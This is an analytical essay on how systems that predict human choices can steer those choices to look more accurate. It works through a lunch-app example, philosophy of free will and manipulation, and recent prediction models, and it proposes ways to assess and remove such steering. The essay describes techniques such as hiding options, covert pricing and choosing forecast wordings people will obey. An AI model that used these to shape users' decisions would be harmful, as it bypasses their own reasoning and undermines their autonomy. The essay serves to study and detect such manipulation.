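# How an agent that predicts human choices can undermine them, and how to tell

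## Predicting a choice, influencing it and constraining it

A predictor is a system whose owner scores it on how well it forecasts people's choices. Shops forecast purchases, streaming services forecast the next film a person will choose, and researchers train language models to forecast survey answers. Some predictors only make forecasts. Others also decide what a person sees, in what order and at what price, and these can become more accurate in two ways. Learning means becoming more accurate by knowing more about how a person chooses, without changing the choice. Steering means becoming more accurate by changing the choice, or the conditions under which the person makes it, so that it is easier to predict. A system can steer even if its designers wanted only good forecasts.

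### Ana's lunch

Suppose a lunch app offers soup and curry. One customer, Ana, orders soup on 60% of days and curry on the other 40%, so if the app guesses soup every day it is right 60% of the time. Any of three changes would bring it to 90%:

- (a) The app learns that Ana orders curry on cold days. Say that 40 days in 100 are cold, and that she orders curry on 35 of those and on 5 of the 60 mild ones. The app guesses curry when it is cold and soup when it is mild, and it is right on 35 + 55 = 90 days.
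- (b) The app moves curry to a second page of the menu. Ana now orders soup on 90 days in 100, and the app goes on guessing soup.
- (c) The app puts a surcharge on curry, with the same result.

Accuracy is the same in all three cases. But when the app learns about the weather, Ana still eats curry 40 times in 100 days. When it hides the curry or raises its price, she eats curry 10 times, so at least 30 of her lunches have changed. An owner who looks only at accuracy cannot see this. The order history shows the drop, but a warm spring or Ana losing her taste for curry could produce the same drop.

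Hiding the curry is a mild case of manipulation, which is influence on a choice that bypasses the person's own reasoning, usually without their noticing. Ana has learned nothing new about soup or curry, and she probably doesn't know that the menu changed. The surcharge is economic pressure, which is a change in the prices, pay, credit or access attached to options. Ana can see the surcharge and weigh it, but the app has set the terms. Coercion is influence through a threat to worsen the options that the influencer doesn't want the person to choose. It would be coercion if the app threatened to close Ana's account if she ordered another curry. Economic pressure can also amount to coercion. A fifty-cent surcharge on a curry hardly does, but a surcharge on the only meal someone can get is a harder case, and philosophers have drawn the line in different places.

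### Six versions of the Petrov incident

It is easy to run together knowing what someone will do and making them do it. Stuart Armstrong, in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, an essay whose idea he developed with Rebecca Gorman, pulls the two apart with a historical case. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw early-warning satellites report five nuclear missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. Against orders, he kept the report to himself. Soviet forces stood ready to launch on warning, so passing it on could easily have started a nuclear war. Armstrong's essay varies the story six ways:

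1. The incident happens as it did.
2. The incident is still under way and Petrov has not made up his mind.
3. The incident is over, but we have not yet heard what he decided.
4. We know that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge.
5. Someone gave him the porridge on purpose, in order to determine his decision.
6. A man with a gun holds Petrov hostage and forces him not to pass on the report.

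The first three versions differ only in the date and in what an observer knows. Petrov's freedom can hardly depend on either, so knowing about a decision doesn't make it less free. The breakfast version is more unsettling, because most people can accept that a decision had causes but not so easily that this one depended on porridge. Still, finding this out changes nothing about Petrov. The same is true of Ana, because the cold weather was already influencing her before her app detected the pattern.

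Armstrong calls it manipulation when someone serves Petrov the porridge in order to determine the outcome. This is puzzling because Petrov eats the same porridge and makes the same decision as before, and the only difference is that someone now intends the result. Someone or something always determines what is for breakfast. Armstrong adds in a note that even if Petrov chose it himself, he chose from what was available that morning.

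The gunman still leaves Petrov two options, staying silent or dying, so in one philosophical sense Petrov is as free as ever. But something has plainly gone wrong, so the kind of freedom people care about must depend partly on outside circumstances. Armstrong thinks coercion is easier to define than manipulation, because people feel it when their options narrow. He counts it as manipulation when the options narrow and nobody notices, and Ana's second menu page is close to that.

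Manipulation is hard to forbid because influence is often unavoidable. Imagine an AI butler that knows how each breakfast would affect Petrov's decision. Whether it serves eggs, porridge or nothing, it will affect the decision in a way it can foresee, so it cannot obey a rule against influencing the decision. Armstrong considers it foolish to try to constrain an AI by restricting its knowledge. He proposes a form of indifference instead, in which the system knows its effect on the decision but ignores that effect when it acts. A menu cannot avoid influence either, because some dish has to come first. If curry sells worse from the second page, that alone is little evidence of manipulation. One also has to ask whether the gain in predictive accuracy played any part in putting it there.

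Readers of the essay disputed the claim that knowledge is harmless. One described a child who is handed a real weapon that looks like a water pistol. The child pulls the trigger freely, but the better the giver could foresee this, the closer the giver comes to murder. That seems right about blame, but the giver also acted, by handing over the weapon. A forecast that leads to no act does not affect the child. The objection does point to a risk from predictors that also control something in the person's surroundings.

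The same discussion produced a rough test for manipulation: if a shopper ends up with blue shoes whatever shoes he wanted at the start, someone has probably manipulated him. A good reply was that a shop assistant who says only blue shoes are left may be telling the truth. Another reader thought the butler could be less manipulative if it told Petrov what it knows about breakfast, so that he could resist an influence he did not endorse. The reader admitted that explanation has limits when the butler is much cleverer than Petrov.

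Some readers saw nothing wrong with manipulation for good ends. One argued that we hire psychotherapists and fitness instructors to change us, and that taking Petrov hostage would be right if nothing else could save people's lives. Armstrong conceded that saving the world is a clearly good case, but said that some people, including him, value not being manipulated. Whether an influence was manipulation is a separate question from whether it was justified, and an assessor who merges the two will tend to overlook well-meant manipulation.

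### How well machines predict choices now

How much a predictor could gain by steering people's choices depends on how well it can learn to predict them without steering. The best-known general predictor of choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks such as picking between slot machines, comparing lotteries and memorising letters. Only the words that recorded a person's response counted towards the training error. They trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

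The team scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln *p* over all choices, where *p* is the probability the model had given to the option the person then picked. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. These scores correspond to a geometric mean probability of about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. In a slot-machine game with three machines, a number missing from its training data, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98.

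Much of the criticism of Centaur is about whether it explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) places it on the path to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The University of Bristol reports in *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* that Bowers and his colleagues tested the model and found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from those of people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) calls it a significant step in predicting behaviour but not yet a reliable stand-in for experimental participants. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they are less reassuring to someone worried about steering, because an app can forecast Ana's lunch, and profit from changing it, without resembling her mind at all.

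Another objection does bear on prediction. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. On two of them, it did so even when given only the person's earlier key presses. It did better with the full text, so it was using the context to some extent, but Liu and Ding suspect it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

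Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested that suspicion more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then blanked out what the participants had seen and what feedback they had received, leaving only the record of choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so the record of choices cannot by itself explain how well models of this type do. The models' accuracy also transferred poorly to new experiments. On new people doing familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur, but on eighteen experiments from outside the training data, only three of the fourteen beat an ordinary language model that had no training on human choices.

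Centaur's data do not follow the same person from one task to another. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data from about 600 people who each worked through several tasks, and found that a person's behaviour in one task helps a little to predict their choices in another. In tasks about risk and delay, the model's score (lower is better) was 0.790 with the person's own record, 0.858 with a stranger's record and 0.889 with no record. These scores correspond to giving the option the person chose a probability of roughly 45%, 42% and 41%.

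The newest work, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026), goes further in predicting individuals. Its model, Chiron, reads part of a person's record (questionnaire answers, essays, social media posts) and predicts the answers the researchers held back. Chiron was right 50.4% of the time on average across 29 domains, while three leading general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. In the four domains kept out of its prediction training, Chiron fell to 39.1%, still ahead of the others. Most of the domains are questionnaires, often with five or more possible answers, so 50% is well above chance. But what people say about tax cheating on a questionnaire may differ from what they do on a tax return. Ye and colleagues warn that inferring people's dispositions could enable targeted manipulation.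 *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of this kind, says there is still no systematic understanding of how well they perform across tasks, contexts and populations.

In all these tests, people had already made their choices, so the forecasts could not influence them and the accuracy came from learning alone. That accuracy was well short of perfect. Oh and Gobet found that their models performed about equally well on familiar experiments, as though they had reached a ceiling, which they relate to the randomness in human responses. A predictor at such a ceiling cannot improve by studying the same information further. New information can raise the ceiling, as the weather did for Ana's app. A predictor that also controls what people see or pay can improve in another way, by making their behavior more regular.

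### The order of an assessment

Before any of the practical work, an assessor needs to know whether being predicted is itself a loss of freedom. If it were, learning about cold days would wrong Ana just as hiding the curry does, and there would be little point in telling them apart. After that the work runs in this order:

1. Fix a standard for when a choice has been undermined. Without one, every effect of a menu on a lunch counts as interference, and the butler can never serve breakfast.
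2. Check whether the predictor gains from making people predictable. This means asking whether a more regular Ana would raise its score, whether its training method could discover that, and whether the trained system acts on it.
3. Search the channels through which it could interfere. It may change what Ana sees and believes. Its forecasts may bring about the choices they announce, as when a message that she will "probably want soup today" leads her to order soup. Or it may change prices, pay, credit or access.
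4. Measure the effect, by comparing what Ana orders with what she would have ordered had the app left her choice alone.
5. Remove the gain from interference, then measure again to see whether it is really gone.

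## Whether being predicted takes away free choice

Philosophers usually define free will as the kind of control people need over their actions to be responsible for them (*Free Will*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Ana's app learned that she orders curry on cold days. If it does nothing with that knowledge, has she lost any control over her lunch? Long before software existed, people asked the same question about God's knowledge of what they would choose.

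### Foreknowledge and determinism

Suppose God knew yesterday that Ana would order soup today. Nobody can now change what God knew yesterday, and God cannot be mistaken, so it seems that nobody, Ana included, can change what she will order. Thomas Aquinas answered this argument in the thirteenth century, in his *Disputed Questions on Truth* and again in the *Summa Theologiae*. He replied, in part, that it doesn't follow that Ana orders soup by necessity, even though it is necessarily true that if God knows she will order it, she will. Similarly, if you see Socrates sitting, he must be sitting, but he is still able to get up.

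The remaining part of the argument is that what God knew yesterday is in the past and can't be changed. Aquinas denied that God's knowledge has a date. In his view, God is outside time and sees the whole of history at once, like someone on a hill who sees everybody on the road while the travellers cannot see who is coming behind them. God knows about Ana's lunch in the way we know about a lunch we are watching, and watching people eat doesn't force them to. Aquinas also held that God's knowledge, joined to God's will, causes things to exist. Critics have wondered how much freedom that leaves, but their worry is about God causing things rather than knowing about them.

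This second part of the answer does not apply to a lunch app, which is not outside time and makes its forecast beforehand, from evidence. If the app could never be wrong, the most likely reason would be that earlier facts had already settled what Ana would order. This is the idea behind determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time.

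The best-known argument that determinism rules out free will is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen developed in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) gives an informal version. If determinism is true, the state of the universe 100 million years ago settled what we choose today. We cannot change that state, so we cannot change our choices either, and we have no free will.

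In his formal version, van Inwagen writes N*p* for "*p* is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about it". He uses two rules. By rule α, if *p* is necessarily true, then N*p*. By rule β, if N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), then N*q*. Let *P* describe the whole world at some time in the distant past, let *L* be the laws of nature, and let *S* be "Ana orders soup today".

1. Necessarily, *P* → (*L* → *S*). This is what determinism claims.
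2. N(*P* → (*L* → *S*)), from line 1 by rule α.
3. N*P*, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
4. N(*L* → *S*), from lines 2 and 3 by rule β.
5. N*L*, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
6. N*S*, from lines 4 and 5 by rule β.

Compatibilists, who think we can have free will even if determinism is true, have to reject one of these steps. They have traditionally replied that "Ana could have ordered curry" only means that she would have ordered it if she had chosen to, which determinism doesn't rule out. But suppose a hypnotist has made it impossible for her to choose curry. She would still have ordered it if she had chosen to, so this account counts her as free, and detecting manipulation requires a better one.

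David Lewis gave a subtler reply in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He held that Ana could have ordered curry even if determinism is true, and that if she had, some law of nature would have failed to hold shortly beforehand. This doesn't give her the power to break laws, because her order would not have caused the failure. Other critics challenged rule β. Thomas McKay and David Johnson (1996) considered a coin that nobody tossed. Nobody can control how a coin lands, so nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, and nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. The two rules then imply that nobody had a choice about its landing neither way, which is false, because someone could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and revised the argument, and philosophers still disagree about the revised version.

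No forecaster appears in the argument's six lines. If the argument works, Ana is unfree even if no one has studied her lunches, and if it fails, an app that can predict her order doesn't fix it. A perfect record of forecasts would be evidence for determinism, but no such record exists. Centaur's forecasts were far from perfect, and forecasts from brain scans have not been better. Nahmias (2015), a philosopher writing in *Scientific American*, noted that early brain activity predicted people's choices only about 10 percent better than a coin flip.

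### Freedom as unpredictability

Some writers think predictability in itself matters to free will. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* cites the nineteenth-century historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought free will required the ability to make a choice that nobody could have predicted.

Aaronson has worked out a modern version in detail. He sets aside much of the free will problem as possibly outside science and concentrates on what he calls Knightian freedom. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds. A radioactive atom is unpredictable, but physicists can calculate the exact odds that it will decay within the next hour, so it has no Knightian freedom. A person has it if no machine that could physically exist could work out even the right probabilities for what they will do. Aaronson suggests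 that the early universe may have contained quantum states with no knowable probabilities, which he calls freebits, and that some of them could reach a brain and affect its decisions. A predictor could not simply scan them, because quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown state. In the blog post that introduced the essay, Aaronson says he remains sceptical of this picture.

A determinist may answer that an event can be determined even if we can't predict it. Aaronson replies that calling an event "determined" means very little if nobody could ever predict it. A believer could equally claim that every event is in an encyclopedia that only God can read. A machine that actually made the predictions would be different. In his example, Alice writes down what Bob will do and seals it in an envelope, which Bob opens after he has acted. Aaronson thinks that if she were reliably right,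 it would radically change how Bob sees himself.

It probably would. Bob may also resent how much Alice knows about him, and privacy is a good enough reason to object. But the prediction in the envelope was already true before Alice wrote it down, and Bob had just as much control over his action as he would have had if she had made no prediction.

Tying freedom to unpredictability faces several objections. Lloyd (2018), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that the randomness in quantum mechanics adds only randomness to a decision, not freedom. Aaronson asks for Knightian uncertainty instead of ordinary randomness, but a reader of his blog asked what measurement could distinguish a photon from deep space carrying Knightian uncertainty from one carrying the ordinary kind. Aaronson also discusses a computer program that draws its unpredictability from a gerbil. He is willing to grant that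 the gerbil is unpredictable in the Knightian sense, but few people would say that connecting it to the program makes the program free.

These objections show at most that unpredictability is not enough for freedom. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* gives a good counterexample to the separate claim that freedom requires unpredictability. Toddlers who answer "no" to every question are completely predictable, yet they say it precisely to exercise their will. Adults are often predictable for better reasons. For example, an honest friend's self-control lets you be nearly certain that she will return your wallet.

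Aaronson also considers the objection that advertisers find people depressingly easy to predict. He answers that this partial predictability is far from the complete predictability that would rule out Knightian freedom. That seems right, and it also means that an app that has noticed a pattern in the weather doesn't threaten freedom as he understands it. Another reader of the blog wrote a short story about a "freebit vampire" that drains its victims of their unpredictability. On Aaronson's view, the victims would have lost something important. But the vampire has to attack people to do this, and they would stay as unpredictable as before if it only forecast their actions.

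### The intervener who never has to act

Many predictors can also act on the people they predict, and sometimes they have no need to. Harry Frankfurt described a case of this kind in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). His target was the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The case goes like this:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not show his hand unless he has to.
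2. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to decide one way.
3. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against the action, he will make sure that Jones decides for it. He might use a terrible threat, hypnosis, or direct control of Jones's brain.
4. Jones, for his own reasons, decides to do what Black wanted. Black does nothing.

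Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stepped in. But Black never did, and Jones would have done the same without him. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as if Black had not been there, so the principle that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise is false. Jones's responsibility depends on why he acted, and he acted for his own reasons.

The main reply is the dilemma defence, which Robert Kane, David Widerker and others developed. It concerns the twitch that Black relies on as a sign of what Jones will decide. If the twitch guarantees the decision, then something before the decision had already determined it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. Frankfurt would then be assuming what he set out to prove. If the twitch is only a good indication, Jones could still have decided the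 other way after the twitch indicated that he would comply, so he did have an alternative.

Derk Pereboom tried to escape the dilemma with a case about tax. Joe is thinking of claiming a deduction he has no right to. He can decide against it only if he first gives serious attention to the moral reasons, and even then he might still decide to claim it. A device in his brain will make him cheat if he starts to pay that attention. He never does, and he cheats without the device firing. Nothing determined his decision, yet he was unable to decide to be honest. Critics point out that he could have started to think about the moral reasons. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a slight alternative could be what makes him responsible.

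Frankfurt's case is much less reassuring about a long run of choices than about a single one. Suppose Ana's app hides the curry whenever it forecasts that she will order it, and that she then always takes soup. Over 100 days, it forecasts curry on all 40 cold days. Hiding the curry changes her lunch on 35 of them, and on the other 5 she would have had soup anyway. On the 60 mild days the app leaves the menu alone, and she orders soup 55 times and curry 5 times. Her order history shows 95 soups. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the 55 soups on mild days are entirely her own choices, even though the app would have interfered if it had forecast curry. But the app caused 35 of the other 40, and the order history doesn't distinguish them from the rest. An assessor needs a record of what the app did each day and, for the days when it did nothing, the rule by which it would have acted.

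Black also has to keep his plan secret. If Jones knew about it, he might comply out of fear, and Black would then have influenced the decision without intervening. Some philosophers go further and hold that living under such power is one way of being unfree, even if its holder never uses it.

### Predictions shown to the chooser

Black doesn't tell Jones what he expects him to do. If he did, Jones might do the opposite out of spite. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to studying the brain, built an argument on this possibility in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as a clock, and that any change in a person's beliefs comes with a change in their brain.

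Suppose an observer calculates from the state of Ana's brain that she will order soup. If Ana believes the forecast, her brain is no longer in that state, so the calculation no longer holds. The observer could make a second forecast that assumes she will believe it. That forecast would be right if she believed it but might be wrong if she didn't, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that until Ana decides, she would not be bound to accept any description of her decision as inevitable, even if an observer who keeps quiet knows what she will do.

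This result doesn't show that Ana is free in the sense van Inwagen had in mind, because the silent observer's forecast is still correct. Aaronson makes this point with the sealed envelope. Alice cannot safely tell Bob beforehand what he will do, but she can easily use the envelope to prove afterwards that she knew.

Proving a forecast wrong doesn't require free will either. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes a device with a red bulb, a green bulb and a button of each colour. A demon who knows everything about the device must announce which bulb will light up by pressing the button of that colour. But the wiring is crossed, so pressing green lights the red bulb and pressing red lights the green one. Every announcement is therefore false, even though the device is deterministic. Syrakos concludes that nobody can predict an outcome correctly while acting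 in a way that makes the prediction false. An announced forecast is one of the causes of what happens next, whether it is about Ana or the light bulbs.

Vladimir Nesov's *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024) revived the idea for an AI far more capable than any human. Suppose it shows you a formal proof that you will order soup. You can still order curry, in which case the proof was wrong. If the proof was correct, the situation in which you read it and order curry never occurs. Researchers who design idealised agents use a similar device, the "chicken rule", under which an agent does the opposite of anything it can prove it will do. This keeps a consistent proof system from settling the agent's action in advance. Nesov concludes that the decision is still yours however well something simulates you, and that a proof can dictate your behavior only if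 you are the sort of person who defers to such proofs.

The best reply in the discussion was that a capable AI would work backwards from the decision it wants. It would search for a proof that you will do a certain thing when you see that very proof, one compelling enough that you go along with it. Or it would skip the proof and tell you whatever leads to that decision. If an agent can predict how your choices depend on what you see, reverse that prediction, and control what you see, it can determine your choice, within the limits of such influence. Similarly, someone who puts a kettle on the stove controls whether the water boils without managing every molecule. Another commenter cautioned that for a given person there may be no message that works by itself, and if one seems to work, much of the effect may come from other things the AI has arranged around that person.

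Suppose an app can tell Ana that she will have soup in 1,000 different ways. She would defy 990 of them and go along with the other 10. An app that picked its wording at random would fail 99 times in 100. An app that could test the wordings on an accurate model of Ana would use only the 10 that work and never fail. Ana would still be able to defy forecasts, but nobody would see her do it because the app would never show her a wording she would defy.

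Nesov answered that manipulation strong enough to guarantee a result destroys the person being manipulated. On this view, whatever acts afterwards is no longer you, so your decisions have not passed to anyone else. A commenter fairly asked whether a cult leader's follower, who can still stop obeying, has ceased to exist in this sense. Even if Nesov is right, his answer would hardly console the person who has been replaced. Another commenter made the practical objection that if something else always arranges the context so that you decide as it wishes, you have lost much of what you wanted from free will, even if you are still the one deciding. An assessor therefore needs to know whether users can defy a forecast and also how the system picks the forecasts it shows, in particular whether it favours those that people will obey.

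### What people think about perfect prediction

Several scientists have claimed that perfect prediction from brain activity would overturn the ordinary idea of free will. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) tested that claim in three experiments in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*. The first used two stories about future brain scanners that predict every decision, and in one of them neuroscientists could also manipulate the decisions. The second stressed that the mind is physical, while the third replaced the scanners with mindreaders and suggested that the mind is not physical. In all three, most people still attributed free will and responsibility to the person in the story unless the story involved manipulation.

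Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, report how 122 students at Georgia State University responded to a version without manipulation. A woman named Jill wears a scanner in a lightweight cap for a month. Neuroscientists predict everything she decides, including how she will vote, with 100% accuracy before she is aware of deciding, but they cannot alter her brain activity. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too. Of the students, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90% agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if this technology existed.

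Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people who gave such answers had not really accepted the story. They gave the 2014 stories to 102 people online and found the same pattern. When the neuroscientists only predicted Jill's choice, 94% said it was free, and when the neuroscientists manipulated it, nobody did. They also asked what else people believed about Jill. Among those who called the predicted vote free, 69% said she could have voted for someone else even after the telltale brain activity had occurred, and 84% said she could have changed her mind after becoming aware of her decision. In this group, 60% said yes to both of these questions and a third, similar one, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. These answers do not fit a story in which the prediction is always right. Rose and colleagues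 argue that people had read their own belief in undetermined choice into the story.

The effect was weaker when Jill only had to press a button with one hand or the other. In that case, 97% called the predicted choice free, but 24% thought she could have used the other hand after the brain activity occurred, about the same as in the manipulation story (29%).

A compatibilist could object that Jill "could have changed her mind" in the ordinary sense that she would have if she had wanted to. The results of a later experiment count against that reading. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement that someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still have used the other hand. Average agreement was 5.23 when the scientists only predicted her choice and 3.12 when they manipulated it. Statistical analyses by Rose and colleagues also suggest that judging Jill free led people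 to think she could have acted differently, and not the reverse. But they measured both judgements in the same survey, so the analyses are weaker evidence about which came first.

Their challenge seriously weakens the claim that most people are comfortable with determinism. It does not weaken the contrast between prediction and manipulation, which they found to be as sharp as Nahmias and his colleagues had. Surveys cannot settle whether Jill is free, but they suggest what users would object to. If the participants assumed the scanner could be wrong, they were imagining the only kind of predictor built so far.

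## Choosing a standard for when a choice has been undermined

The people in those surveys objected when neuroscientists intervened in Jill's brain to change her vote. A lunch app that moves curry to the second page of a menu is a much less clear case, and philosophers who agree about Jill may well disagree about Ana. An assessor has to choose a standard before seeing the results, because one who chooses afterwards can reach whatever verdict is convenient.

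We can compare the standards using four interferences, the first two of which are familiar. The app hides the curry on a second page, adds a visible fifty-cent surcharge to it, falsely tells Ana it has sold out, or takes fifty cents off the soup. Suppose the app does each of these because it makes Ana easier to predict, and each cuts her curry orders from 40 in 100 days to 10.

### Desires a person stands behind

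In one family of accounts, whether a choice has been undermined depends only on the mind of the person choosing. The best-known is from Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, and is based on the desires people have about their desires. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* (Sider) defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the desire that moves them to act. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. For example, an addict may crave a drug and also want that craving not to move him. If he takes the drug anyway, his will is not free on this account, because it isn't the will he wants to have.

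To apply this, an assessor would ask Ana which motives she wants to determine her choice of lunch and compare them with the motives that do. Hiding the curry probably passes, because on a cold day she sees soup, wants something hot, and has nothing against acting on that wish. The surcharge passes too if she approves of her own thrift. On days when she wanted curry, Ana does lose some freedom of action, which is roughly the freedom to do what one wants, but Frankfurt distinguishes this from freedom of the will. The verdict on her will changes only if the app works through a motive she disowns, such as a habit of grabbing whatever comes first that she has been trying for months to break.

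But influence can also change the higher desires. Given enough time, a system might make Ana want to be the sort of person who wants soup, and she would then pass the test. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), he held that once people identify with their motives, how they came to do so makes no difference to their freedom. He later added that circumstances outside our control form everyone's character anyway. The position is consistent, but an assessor who adopted it would have to approve manipulation so thorough that it changed people's higher desires too.

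### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people control an action in the way responsibility requires if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To be moderately responsive, it must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. There must also be at least one possible situation where the same mechanism operates and the person has sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

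The test is to change the reasons and see whether the choice changes. Ana passes it easily in both cases. If the soup started making her ill, she would turn the page or pay the fifty cents. Fischer and Ravizza treat ignorance as a separate excuse, so neither her not knowing where the curry is nor the false "sold out" notice counts against her control.

Alfred Mele objects that a single possible situation is too weak a requirement. He imagines Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he would not go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would run outside if his house caught fire. Fred meets the condition, but he hardly seems to control whether he stays at home. Fischer and Ravizza reply that a mechanism able to react to one reason for acting differently can react to any such reason, which is hard to believe in Fred's case.

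An assessor can avoid the problem by measuring how strongly a choice responds to a reason. Before the app interfered, Ana ordered curry on 35 of 40 cold days (88%) and 5 of 60 mild ones (8%), a gap of 79 percentage points. Afterwards she orders it 10 times. Even if all ten orders fall on cold days, she orders it on 25% of cold days and no mild ones, so the weather makes less than a third of the difference it used to make. But the surcharge produces the same figures, and in that case Ana is responding to a different reason, the price. A drop in responsiveness therefore helps to detect interference but doesn't show whether the interference bypassed her judgement.

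### Where a desire came from

Mele thinks the history of a desire matters to whether a person is autonomous. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he describes Beth, an easygoing philosopher whose dean wishes she worked as hard as one of her colleagues. Brainwashers study the colleague and, without Beth's knowledge, implant the same values in her. She now loves work, endorses that love on reflection, and responds to reasons exactly as the colleague does. Mele holds that the colleague is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and she cannot simply shed the values they gave her.

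To apply this, an assessor traces a preference back to see whether the person could have examined it as it formed. Neither the second page nor the surcharge gives Ana a new preference at first, so both pass this test. After a year of rarely seeing curry, she may lose her taste for it, and the assessor would then need to know whether the app caused the change and whether she had any chance to notice. Mele also thinks autonomy requires beliefs good enough for informed deliberation. For example, a ruler whose staff invent everything he hears about his kingdom is not really governing it. The false notice fails this condition, and so, less clearly, does the second page.

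Nobody chose their first values, but Mele argues that a test based on how people got their values needn't count everyone's choices as undermined. His reason is that a capacity has to exist before anyone can bypass it. A small child has little capacity to examine values, but Beth was an adult and could examine hers.

Derk Pereboom doubts that any such distinction can rescue responsibility if determinism is true. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) he tells four stories about Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons:

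1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain with a radio-like device and make him reason selfishly, moment by moment.
2. Neuroscientists built Plum so that he would usually reason selfishly, and have left him alone since.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Nobody set out to shape Plum. Determinism is true, and ordinary causes led him to reason in the same way.

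In every story Plum endorses the desire he acts on and responds to reasons, so he satisfies both Frankfurt's account and the responsiveness condition. Pereboom argues that Plum is plainly not responsible when neuroscientists control him from moment to moment, and that no difference between one story and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic story either, and that no one in a deterministic world is responsible.

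Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the stories. They may say that Plum is hardly an agent at all when he is under constant control, or that it matters that someone else intended the result. Pereboom replies to the second point that people judge Plum the same way if a machine that nobody designed has the same effect on him. In *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Michael McKenna (2008) starts with the ordinary story and reasons back to the others. He argues that it is at least an open question whether Plum is responsible in the ordinary story, so if nothing relevant changes between the stories, it is also an open question in the others.

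An assessor can leave this dispute open, because Pereboom's conclusion is about whether people deserve blame. Even in a deterministic world, Ana orders one thing when the app hides the curry and another when it doesn't, and an assessor can find out what she orders in each case. But a user who says "yes, that's what I wanted" has not shown that the system didn't interfere with the choice. In Pereboom's stories, Plum endorses his motives and responds to reasons even while scientists are controlling his brain.

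### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) focuses instead on what the influencer does. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion.

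Hiding the curry fits the description of manipulation well. It exploits people's tendency not to look past the first page, and Ana doesn't know the curry has been hidden. Only the intention is in doubt, because perhaps nobody at the company wanted it hidden. The surcharge isn't manipulation, because it appears on the bill. It would come closer if the app charged only Ana, when she was hungriest, and let her think everybody paid the same.

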